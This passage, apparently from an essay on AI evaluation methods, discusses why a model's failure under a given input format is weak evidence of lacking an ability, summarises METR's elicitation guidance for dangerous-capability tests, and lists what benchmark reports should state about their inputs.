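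A real weakness can be limited to one generation of models. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. The failure didn't seem to come from an unfair test, so Firestone considers it a deep difference between the networks and people. But the result concerns networks of a particular design, so we can't use it to predict what later designs will be able to do.

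AI-resistant questions must also remain fair to students. An unusual diagram may be as hard for students as for a model, and a question that both get wrong can't distinguish between them. Ga and Chang don't report how students did on each question, and they leave comparing student and model errors to future research. Choosing questions because models fail them could easily add the construct-irrelevant difficulty that testers try to avoid.

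*AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026) reports that Seoul's education superintendent, Jung Geun-sik, asked at a forum in November 2026 whether the CSAT would remain viable beyond the next year or two. The superintendent had earlier proposed abolishing it by 2040. More than 130 schools, up from 66 in 2025, are testing Chaeum AI, which proposes scores for students' written answers. Written answers would change what an exam measures, but models can write them too, so schools would still have to keep AI out of the exam room.

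### What a failure means in a safety evaluation

Safety evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws that an attacker could exploit. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the input format, so failure in one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A short calculation shows how weak it can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't find a certain kind of flaw. The test presents the code as a dense screenshot, and a model with the ability would still fail 60 percent of the time because of the format. A model without it always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

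0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 percent

The failure lowered the probability only from 50 to 37.5 percent. If the evaluator had typed out the code, and a capable model would then fail only 5 percent of the time, a failure would have lowered the probability to just under 5 percent. Failures in several formats add less evidence than they seem to if they share a cause, such as an output limit that is too low in all of them.

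METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tries to reduce this problem through elicitation, which means working to bring out a model's full ability. In its 2024 *autonomy evals guide*, METR tells evaluators to correct easily fixable failures, even during the final test. It calls failures "spurious" if they don't reflect a real limit of the model. METR hopes a small, experienced team can reach the recommended level of elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of work.

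METR also warns that the method can err in both directions. It may underestimate a model if an easily fixable limitation doesn't show up as a specific failure. In a test with images, a model might skip its working and give a short wrong answer. Since nothing crashes and the model doesn't refuse, the evaluator may see no fault to correct. The method may overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, for example by supplying the content of every graph the model misreads.

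In a test with documents, evaluators can ask whether the person they are worried about could make the same correction:

| What went wrong | Correction | Who could make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software shrank the page until the print was illegible | Send a larger image | Anyone |
| The response reached the output limit | Raise the limit or ask one question at a time | Almost anyone |
| The model used the wrong graph | Crop the page | Anyone who can match the graph to the question |
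| The model misread a technical diagram | Describe the diagram | Someone who understands it |
| The model drew the wrong conclusion from correct data | Explain the conclusion | Someone who already has the knowledge |

If the worry is about novices, the evaluator should make the first three corrections and count the last two as failures of the model. If it is about experts who want to work faster, describing the diagram may also be realistic help. The evaluator should decide which help to allow before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss an alarming success as needing too much help or to accept a reassuring failure as real.

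### What to report about the inputs

A report of a benchmark score should state:

- which claim the score supports: what the model can do, what it will do for users, or how it compares with people
- the exact model version, the date, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the output limit and any tools
- what the model received in each request, including the number of questions and the size of each image on arrival
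- who or what prepared the transcriptions and figure descriptions, and how people checked them
- the scores in every condition tested, with the number of runs and the share of responses without a usable answer
- which failures the evaluators corrected, and how
- the score in a blind control
- for a comparison with people, who they were, how they scored and in which format they took the test
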